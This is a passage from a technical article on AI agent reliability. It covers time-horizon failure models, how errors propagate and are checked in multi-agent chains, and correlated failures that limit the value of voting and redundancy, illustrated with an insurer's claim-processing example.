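P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon. This is the law of radioactive decay, with T₅₀ as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether one thinks of an hour's task as six parts of ten minutes or sixty parts of one minute, since the product is the same.

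To find the length that the agent completes 99% of the time, set P(t) to 0.99 and solve for t:

T₉₉ = T₅₀ × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.0145 × T₅₀

The 99% horizon is therefore about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to about 1.7 minutes. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

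Ord found that this curve, with one adjustable parameter, fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data. If Ord's model is right, it suggests that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

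### Evidence against a constant rate

Later results fit a constant failure rate less well. According to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the suggestion of a constant rate. A new analysis had added a second parameter, k, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

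P(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in each further minute as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most AI agents and significantly below 1 for all of them. For humans, the estimate was about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the two versions give these chances of success:

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
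|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |

A falling rate makes success more likely on long tasks but makes near-certain success harder to get on short ones. With k = 0.6, this agent's 99% horizon shrinks from 1.7 minutes to about six seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. The available data aren't enough to tell which estimate is right. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

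Perhaps the rate falls because agents recover from errors or get past the riskiest part of a task early. Recovery might also explain the human results. In METR's original data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would give 6%. But these people differed in ability, which Ord noted can produce the same pattern by itself.

Mixing easy and hard tasks has a similar effect on the results for AI agents. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than others. Among the long tasks, an agent completes mostly those with low failure rates, so average success falls more slowly with length than it would at a single constant rate. This slower decline makes the agent look as if it recovers from mistakes, even if it never corrects one.

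METR has evidence of such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success in every run, all six results would agree only 3% of the time. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks GPT-5 can do, with much less variation between runs of the same task. This doesn't rule out recovery, but GPT-5's failures are hard to see as random accidents that happen at the same rate in every task.

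Two further analyses cast doubt on the idea that a longer task is just more of the same work. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the strength of an opponent in chess. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task of length t is T₅₀/(T₅₀ + t), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This puts the 80% horizon at 1/4 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at 1/99 of it. The first ratio is almost exactly what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On this view, agents fail at long tasks because the tasks are harder, not because they offer more chances to make a mistake.

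Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. The risk of failure therefore does not seem to be constant per minute of human work. If it were, an agent that completes 95% of three-minute tasks should complete only 60% of 30-minute tasks.

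### The newest measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant failure rate and two minutes with a falling rate (k = 0.6).

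The 50% horizon is uncertain for the strongest models. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, for which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the model could do most of them. The new results cover longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times are estimates.

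The horizons also depend on how researchers analyse the data. When METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical model, recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is more secure than the horizon of any one model.

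A larger question is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. They have clear instructions and computers can score them automatically, and METR describes them as much cleaner than most paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes for the companies' own research tasks. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from other test scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Even a much smaller gap would make it unsafe to use a benchmark result in the product rule for a different kind of work.

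### Dividing a long task among agents

These results also affect the decision whether to build a composed system. Suppose an orchestrator could give a two-hour task to one agent with a 50% chance of success, or divide it into four half-hour parts for four sub-agents. Under a constant failure rate, each sub-agent would succeed about 84% of the time, and all four would succeed about 50% of the time (0.84⁴). With perfect handoffs, dividing the task would neither help nor hurt.

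With k = 0.6, each half-hour part has a 74% chance of success, and the product of all four is only 30%. Whether dividing the task would lower its chance of success that much depends on why the failure rate falls. If an agent becomes more reliable because it gets to know the task, four new agents would each have to start again, and 30% could be about right. But if the rate falls only because METR's suite mixes easy and hard tasks, dividing an easy task produces four easy parts. The sub-agents would then tend to succeed on the same tasks, and this positive covariance would bring the true figure back to 50%.

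METR's curves cannot show which of these would happen. Its tasks involve no work with other agents, and it deliberately chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. The developer would have to run the single agent and the four sub-agents on the same tasks and compare the results.

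## How an error in one agent reaches the others

Agents that divide a task between them depend on each other's mistakes as well as their own. An error propagates when one agent's wrong output changes what a later agent produces. If the insurer's reading agent misreads a $400 claim as $4,000, a later agent can respond in four ways:

- It may correct the error, for example by asking for a second reading.
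- It may pass the error on, as when the policy agent copies $4,000 into its own result.
- It may alter the error. The calculation agent subtracts the $100 excess and arrives at $3,900, so a search for the misread amount would no longer find it.
- It may amplify the error. If the reading agent marks $4,000 as a guess and the policy agent reports it as confirmed, the remaining agents have less reason to question it.

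*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of amplification in a chain of forecasting agents. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Whether an error has grown can depend on how one measures it. The misread claim and the payment are both $3,600 too high, so the error has not grown in dollars. As a percentage of the correct amount, however, it has grown from 900% (of a $400 claim) to 1,200% (of a $300 payment). A figure for "error amplification" is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is defined.

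### Reliability on the inputs an agent receives

The exact formula for a chain in which any failure is fatal counts only the claims on which every agent succeeds. To count the errors that a later agent corrects as well, let x₁ stand for what the first agent does, x₂ for what the second does, and so on. The probability of any particular course of events in a chain of four agents is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃)

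where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the reading agent misreads 5% of claims and the policy agent fails to correct 60% of those. The calculation agent fails to correct 80% of the errors that reach it, and the payment agent 90%. Misreadings then cause wrong payments on 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.2% of claims.

Each rate in this product applies only to errors that got past the earlier agents. If the policy agent catches the absurd amounts, the calculation agent receives mostly plausible ones. A developer who tested the calculation agent on a random sample of misreadings would probably overestimate how many it corrects in use.

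A simpler version of the formula assumes that only the latest input matters. Let *a* be the probability that an agent's output is right when its input is right, and *c* the probability that its output is right when its input is wrong. If a share q of results is right before the agent, the share afterwards is

q′ = a × q + c × (1 − q)

With *a* at 0.95 for every agent, the value of *c* makes little difference to a short chain but a large one to a long chain:

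| Chance of correcting a wrong input (c) | Right after 4 agents | Right after 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 91% |

The top row follows the ordinary product rule. In the other rows, reliability levels off at c/(1 − a + c), the point where agents correct errors as fast as they introduce new ones. All three chains would look identical in tests on clean inputs, because such tests measure only *a*.

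Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *COCO*. They state that the distance between a chain's final output and the ideal one is at most (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂)…(1 + εₙ), where each ε is one agent's error, and conclude that errors build up exponentially. But this upper limit shows only how large the distance could be. It also equals 1 when no agent makes any error, so it is a poor guide to the size of small errors.

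### Predicting how far an error spreads

Treating every input as simply right or wrong leaves out how serious the error is and what kind it is. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure how much an error changes the input and output of each agent. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), works as follows:

1. The researchers run a workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error, such as a wrong date.
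2. A language model, called the observer, compares the two runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four channels: factual errors, hallucinations (invented content), faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.
3. For each agent, the researchers fit two sets of weights. One describes input assembly, meaning how differences in earlier agents' outputs combine into a difference in this agent's input. The other describes the agent's response, meaning how a difference in its input becomes a difference in its output.
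4. To predict the effect of a new error, they measure it only where it enters. They then work through the agents in order, feeding each predicted output into the next prediction.

In symbols, if f lists the differences that reach an agent, then

input difference = A × f

output difference = M × input difference

A and M are matrices because an error on one channel can cause a difference on another. For instance, a wrong fact might lead an agent to write about something irrelevant.

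This example uses one channel and invented weights. Someone changes the amount on a claim form, and the observer scores the change as 0.80. The reading agent has a response weight of 0.5, so its output differs by 0.40. The policy agent receives all of that difference and has a response weight of 0.3, so its output differs by 0.12.

The calculation agent receives both results, with assembly weights of 0.6 for the reading agent's output and 0.5 for the policy agent's. Its input therefore differs by 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.30. Its response weight is 1.2, so its output differs by 0.36, which means it has amplified the error that the policy agent dampened. Separate weights for assembly and response let a developer distinguish an agent that reacts badly from one that only receives bad input.

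Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six workflows: a sequential chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a mesh. Their benchmark has ten task settings. Seven cover subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and the other three have questions that require facts from several documents. Each setting has 100 questions for fitting the weights, 20 for validation, and 30 for testing.

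In the main test, which used one of the multi-document settings, REPA ranked conditions by how strongly the final output responded to an error. Its ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Direct regression, which predicts the final difference from the inserted error and ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

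Some of this advantage probably comes from knowing where the error entered. The direct regression used one fit for all entry points, so it made the same prediction for an error that reached one agent as for an equally large error that reached all of them.

REPA was much less accurate about the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the observer's scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across the ten settings, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. On the photosynthesis questions, for example, REPA ranked the conditions well (correlation 0.82) but was off by 0.39 on average.

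A REPA score measures susceptibility, or how strongly the final output changes when someone inserts an error. Even a perfect score would not give the probability of failure. To estimate that, a developer would also need to know how often such errors arise in use and how often the resulting change makes the answer wrong. A highly susceptible system may rarely fail if its agents rarely make mistakes. The change may even improve the answer, since the normal run can also be wrong.

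The measurements are also "local" only in a limited sense, because Yu and colleagues fitted the weights for each agent from runs of the whole workflow and refitted them for each model and workflow. The results show that measurements of agents inside a system can predict how that system responds to errors, but not that the insurer could test its four agents separately and predict how a new combination would behave.

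The observer is another weak point because, when it scored the runs for the prediction test, it could see which error the researchers had tried to insert, although it was instructed to ignore this. In a later check, the observer agreed well with stronger models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on hallucinations (0.60). But that check used a different scoring method, so it does not validate the earlier scores.

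Yu and colleagues also measured accuracy directly. When they put an error into the input shared by all the agents, average accuracy over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they put it into only one agent's input, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. One likely reason is that when the error is shared, no agent has a correct version to compare it with. The drop also varied by workflow. With the same model and a shared error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh and from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

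A good ranking can still help a developer decide what to repair. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled some agents by replacing their instructions, then used a variant of REPA to choose one agent to restore. Restoring it raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

### A wrong figure that later agents treat as fact

Errors can also become harder to recognise as they move along a chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent after the researcher sees only the previous agent's text.

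In one example, the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply-chain disruption. The reviewer approves the report because it has no filings to consult and finds no inconsistencies, since the whole account follows from the wrong figure.

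Singh and Pawar describe an error's spread between agents as a Markov process, in which the chance of each change depends only on the error's present state. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. To measure the process, they inserted 346 wrong numbers into the researcher agent's output on 140 questions. GPT-4o, judging only whether the claims seemed plausible, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher agent's output but 50.9% in the final report.

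Detection also depends on how plausible the error is. When four other models checked the researcher's output, they caught 71% to 98% of altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts. A change of several percentage points often looks absurd, whereas $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing. A developer who tests an agent with obvious errors will therefore overestimate how well it corrects subtle ones.

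### Where to place checks

In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar placed a simple program after each of the first three agents to compare its figures with reference values. They define the escape rate at each handoff as the share of errors the check there missed. The rates were 24.6% after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer. Multiplying them gives the predicted share of errors that survive to the final report:

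0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured share was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar say the gap arose because the checks missed numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted. A larger problem is that the three rates are not the conditional probabilities that the product requires.

The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. Of the 85 errors that escaped the first check, the later checks caught only five. If the second check had caught 51.7% of those 85, the first two together would have caught 88%. Instead, the second check mostly caught errors that the first had already flagged but the analyst had kept using.

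The rate of 89.3% is also easy to misread. Singh and Pawar take it to mean that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. But most of the errors were no longer in the text by then:

| Check after | Errors still in the text | Errors caught | Approximate share caught of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
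| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Checking does get harder after the writer, though the decline is much smaller than the escape rates suggest.

Singh and Pawar advise developers to put the first check between the researcher and the analyst and the second between the analyst and the writer, and to leave out the third if resources are short. The first check found the most errors, but the analyst ignored many of its warnings, and the share of errors still in the text fell most between the analyst and the writer. No run used the first check alone, so the experiment cannot show how many errors would have survived with only that check.

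The advice also depends on where errors begin. Singh and Pawar inserted every error just before the first check, which naturally made that check the most useful. It could not catch mistakes that the analyst or writer made later. An insurer whose calculation agent makes most of the mistakes should put its first check after that agent.

Checking only at the end made almost no difference in the experiment. Errors survived 60.7% of the time with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after each of the first three agents. However, the final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The insurer could do better by having its final check stop the payment and alert an employee.

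Catching an error doesn't guarantee a correct report, either. In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one didn't replace it. When the monitor in Liang and colleagues' system, COCO, finds an error, the system returns the workflow to the point before the faulty agent ran, then reruns that agent with its failed output and an explanation of what was wrong. Later agents then receive a new result instead of a warning about the old one.

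Singh and Pawar's agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind current models. Newer models may follow corrections more reliably, but even a very capable reviewer would still have little reason to doubt a plausible number without the filings.

### Failures in recorded runs

In experiments with inserted errors, researchers follow mistakes they chose in advance. To find out what goes wrong without inserted errors, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied traces, the full records of what agents did and wrote during a task, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their classification, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), has 14 types of failure in three categories.

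*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases its classification on a close reading of 150 traces with expert annotators. It reports that the annotators' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A language model then helped apply the classification to 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building agent systems.

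| Category | Examples | Share in 1,642 traces | Share in an earlier set of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a step, losing the conversation history | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting a conversation, ignoring another agent's input | 32.3% | 36.9% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking a result inadequately | 23.5% | 21.3% |

Both sets of percentages, which later papers quote, are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often a system fails. They also don't show where each failed run first went wrong. If the policy agent returns old terms and an audit agent approves them, the approval is a verification failure, but the error that led to the wrong payment began with the policy agent. Fixing either agent could prevent the wrong payment.

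MAST also covers failures in which no wrong fact travels from one agent to another. For example, an agent that repeats a step may use up its budget before it finishes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another such failure, in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A developer who looked only for the spread of false statements would miss both problems.

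The proportions depend on how developers build their systems. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the 14 types (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting a conversation) do not arise when each agent keeps a separate context. The insurer could use MAST as a list of problems to look for, but it would need to count failures in its own system to learn which are common.

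### What the amplification figures measure

If the way agents are connected affects how errors spread, a developer would like to know which arrangement contains them best. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs:

- In the independent design, agents work alone, and a final step joins their results without comparing them.
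- In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs the agents and checks their work.
- In the decentralised design, the agents debate with each other.
- The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

The study covered 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, using the same tools and prompts and a matched amount of computation. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

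No design was best for every task. On financial analysis, the centralised design raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, it lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object, but the team split these steps into separate jobs and used much of its budget on messages. The study's most robust finding was that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks.

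The centralised design seemed to correct some kinds of error. Omissions of something already established fell to 8.3%, from 15.8–25.2% with a single agent, and accumulated numerical errors fell to 18.3%, from 20.9–24.1%. In the hybrid design, however, numerical errors rose to 26.4% as rounding errors spread between agents.

The paper's best-known figures are much more dramatic. Others quote it as showing that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. Yet another passage says that independent agents amplify errors by 4.6%. The figures come from different measures:

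| Measure | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Failure rate, relative to a single agent | 1.0 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual error rate, relative to a single agent | 1.0 | 1.046 | about 0.77 |

Kim and colleagues define trace-level amplification as the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, and estimate it from the tokens in the traces. It cannot be a multiple of the failure rate, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a system that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often.

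Kim and colleagues put the ratio of multi-agent to single-agent failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give ratios of 1.18 for the independent design and 1.01 for the centralised one, so on this measure centralised agents failed about as often as a single agent.

The 4.6% is the relative increase in factual errors when independent agents replace a single agent. If a single agent had a factual error rate of 20%, independent agents would have a rate of 20.9%. The three designs in which agents or an orchestrator check the work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, which would lower the rate from 20% to 15.5%. The 0.77 in the table for the centralised design comes from this average, because Kim and colleagues give no separate figure for that design.

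The paper contributes to the confusion because its introduction describes the 17.2 as individual mistakes that cascade to the final output, while its definition refers to extra work. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Independent agents exchange no messages, the study recorded no coordination failures among them, and they needed only 58% more turns than a single agent. The main text gives no formula to explain how extra work from coordination failures could reach a factor of 17.2.

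The trace-level amplification factor also did little to explain which systems succeeded. In a statistical model that included each system's other features, it had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.66), though there was some evidence that its effect varied with how well a single agent did. Kim and colleagues gave each design one fixed value for all six benchmarks, so the analysis had only five values and could not easily separate amplification from the other differences between the designs. The success rates are a better basis for estimating how often a system will fail.

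## Agents that fail together and the value of redundancy

If one agent fails too often, a developer can add other agents to check its work. Several agents can do the same job and vote, as when the insurer accepts any amount that at least two of three reading agents report. Or one agent can review another's work and send back anything that looks wrong.

Both methods rest on an idea from 1956, when the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running several copies of each part and taking a majority vote. He assumed that the voting parts could fail too, so the machine could never be more reliable than the last voting part.

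Suppose each reading agent misreads 5% of forms and the agents fail independently. The probability that at least two of three fail is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

With thirteen agents, a majority would fail on about one form in a million. Reviewing reduces errors in a similar way. If an agent misreads 5% of forms and its reviewer misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of forms go through with a wrong amount.

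How much voting helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. The steady and erratic reading agents described earlier were both 80% accurate. If the insurer runs the erratic agent three times and takes a majority vote, accuracy rises to about 90%. The steady agent stays at 80%, because it misreads the same 20 forms in every run.

### Common causes

A common cause is a single source that makes several agents fail together. Three reading agents might share a model, a badly worded prompt or a blurred scan. Engineers often measure this with a "beta factor", the share of an agent's failures that comes from a common cause. The table assumes that a common cause makes every agent fail at once and that the remaining failures are independent.

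| Share of failures with a common cause | One agent | Vote of three | Vote of thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Even at a 10% share, the common cause occurs on 0.5% of forms, and adding more agents to the vote cannot bring the failure rate below that.

A developer could spend the same money on letting one agent think for longer instead of having several agents vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two options in a theoretical example, in which longer thinking gradually lowers an agent's failure rate from 16% towards 8%. The result depends on the correlation between the agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. Voting did better at correlations of 0 and 0.2, and longer thinking did better at 0.5 and 0.8.

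### Programs written by separate teams

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. They expected the teams to make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions separately, and each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted.

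They then ran all 27 versions on a million further cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But on 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as we would expect if the versions failed independently. On two of those cases, eight versions failed at once. Some of the students had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

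Combining the versions still improved reliability. A single version failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, whereas a vote of three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37. Redundancy therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. A developer who assumed that the versions failed independently would have expected a factor of several hundred, with the vote failing on only about one case in a million.

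### Different models with the same wrong answers

Language models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

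This matters for voting because two wrong agents can form a majority only if they give the same wrong answer. Some of the agreement probably reflects tempting wrong options, which would also attract people answering independently. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Developers can look for models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' answers to open-ended prompts compress together, since texts with a similar structure take up less space as one file than as two. Among 38 models, pairs whose answers compressed poorly together tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest. Under majority vote, teams of five models chosen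 with this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other teams of similar ability.

### What the 90% figure measures

Bhardwaj and colleagues reported the 90% figure for shared failures in a two-agent chain from 6,000 tasks in which both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small. Each agent failed on more than a third of these tasks. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on about 14% of the tasks, but both failed on about 35%.

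In the remaining tasks, the second agent ran on either a smaller Mistral model or Google's Gemma. The association was also weaker with a different model in two further arrangements of agents, but using a model from a different company did not weaken it further. This is limited evidence about companies, because the experiment tried only one replacement from each company. The replacements also differed from Mistral Small in ability, so different blind spots may not be the only reason for the weaker association.

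A smaller run used Grok 4.5 as the first agent and another company's model as the second. It gives some evidence on whether the second agent inherits the first one's failures.

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 1,788 | 80 | 1,868 |
| First agent fails | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 1,788 | 113 | 1,901 |

The second agent failed on all 33 tasks that the first agent failed and on 4% of the tasks where the first succeeded, although the two used different models. Either the second agent inherited the first's mistakes or the 33 tasks were hard for both. Second agents also failed less often when they followed Grok (5.9%) than when they followed Mistral Small (36.9%). Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference to cleaner input.

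Propagation therefore probably explains part of the 90%. It could even explain the weaker association with a different second model, if that model was better at detecting bad input. To find out, a developer could run the second agent twice on each task, once with the first agent's actual output and once with a correct version. Failures that disappear with the correct version were caused by the first agent's errors.

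Without such a test, the 90% describes only two agents in a chain and can't be taken as the joint failure rate of two copies that vote without seeing each other's work.

### Hard tasks and shared weaknesses

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, avoided this problem by keeping the agents apart. They used the card game Hanabi, in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for giving and reading hints, and a language model had to infer the conventions from a transcript of the opening rounds. The researchers asked each model about 250 games, four times per game, and then calculated how often three copies would all misjudge the same player.

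These results are for players who had received a hint, which was the only evidence about their convention:

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
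| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

The last column gives the number of independent copies that would all be wrong as often as the three actual copies were. It is the logarithm of the "all three wrong" rate divided by the logarithm of the "one copy wrong" rate. For Opus 5.5, that is ln(0.090) / ln(0.115) = 1.11, so the second and third copies added very little.

The error rate of a single copy falls by almost two-thirds from the top of the table to the bottom, but the rate at which all three copies fail falls by less than half. The stronger models mostly got rid of errors that vary from run to run. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misjudged a player, the other three did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Setting Opus 5.5 to think for much longer used 13 times as many tokens but made its copies neither more accurate nor more independent.

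Copies of a model can fail together because a task is hard for every model or because that model has a particular weakness. To separate these causes, Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model in which the chance of an error depends only on how hard a player is to judge and how accurate the language model is. Shared difficulty alone made joint errors 4 to 11 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. It explained all the joint errors of GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5. Copies of Opus 5.5, however, failed together 1.66 times as often as shared difficulty predicted, which suggests a weakness specific to that model.

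The remedy for shared failures depends on their cause. In teams of different Claude models, all the members misjudged a player 7.5% of the time. Three copies of Opus 5.5 did so more often, even though most members of the mixed teams were less accurate than Opus 5.5. Mixing the models removed the excess shared errors due to a particular model but not those due to difficulty. If the insurer's agents all misread a blurred form, asking for a clearer scan would help more than adding another model.

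Keeping voters from seeing each other's answers may also help. In data on human forecasters, Beaumaster and Schrater found that two people on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such excess. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so this evidence is only suggestive.

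### The limit on combining models

If every agent gives a wrong answer, no method of choosing among their answers can find the right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set a limit on voting and on routing, in which software sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. If all the models are wrong on a share β of questions, the accuracy of any such method is at most 1 − β.

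Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17, so β was 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time, and a perfect method of choosing among all 67 would have reached 94.8%.

Measuring the models in pairs is not enough to find β. Suppose three reading agents each misread 100 of 1,000 forms, and each pair shares 10 of those errors, exactly as independence would predict. Those facts are compatible with both of these cases:

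| | Shared errors on the same forms | Shared errors on different forms |
|---|---|---|
| Forms each agent misreads | 100 | 100 |
| Forms each pair misreads | 10 | 10 |
| Forms all three misread | 10 | 0 |
| Forms on which a majority fails | 10 | 30 |

When the pairs share errors on different forms, at least one agent reads every form correctly, so a perfect selector would never fail. But a majority vote fails three times as often as in the other case, so a high limit doesn't guarantee that a simple vote will come near it. The insurer would have to record all three agents' results on the same forms and apply the voting rule it intends to use.

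Chen formed every possible team of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the team's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. But when the models were similarly accurate, a team of three different models beat three samples of the best model by about 2.7 points.

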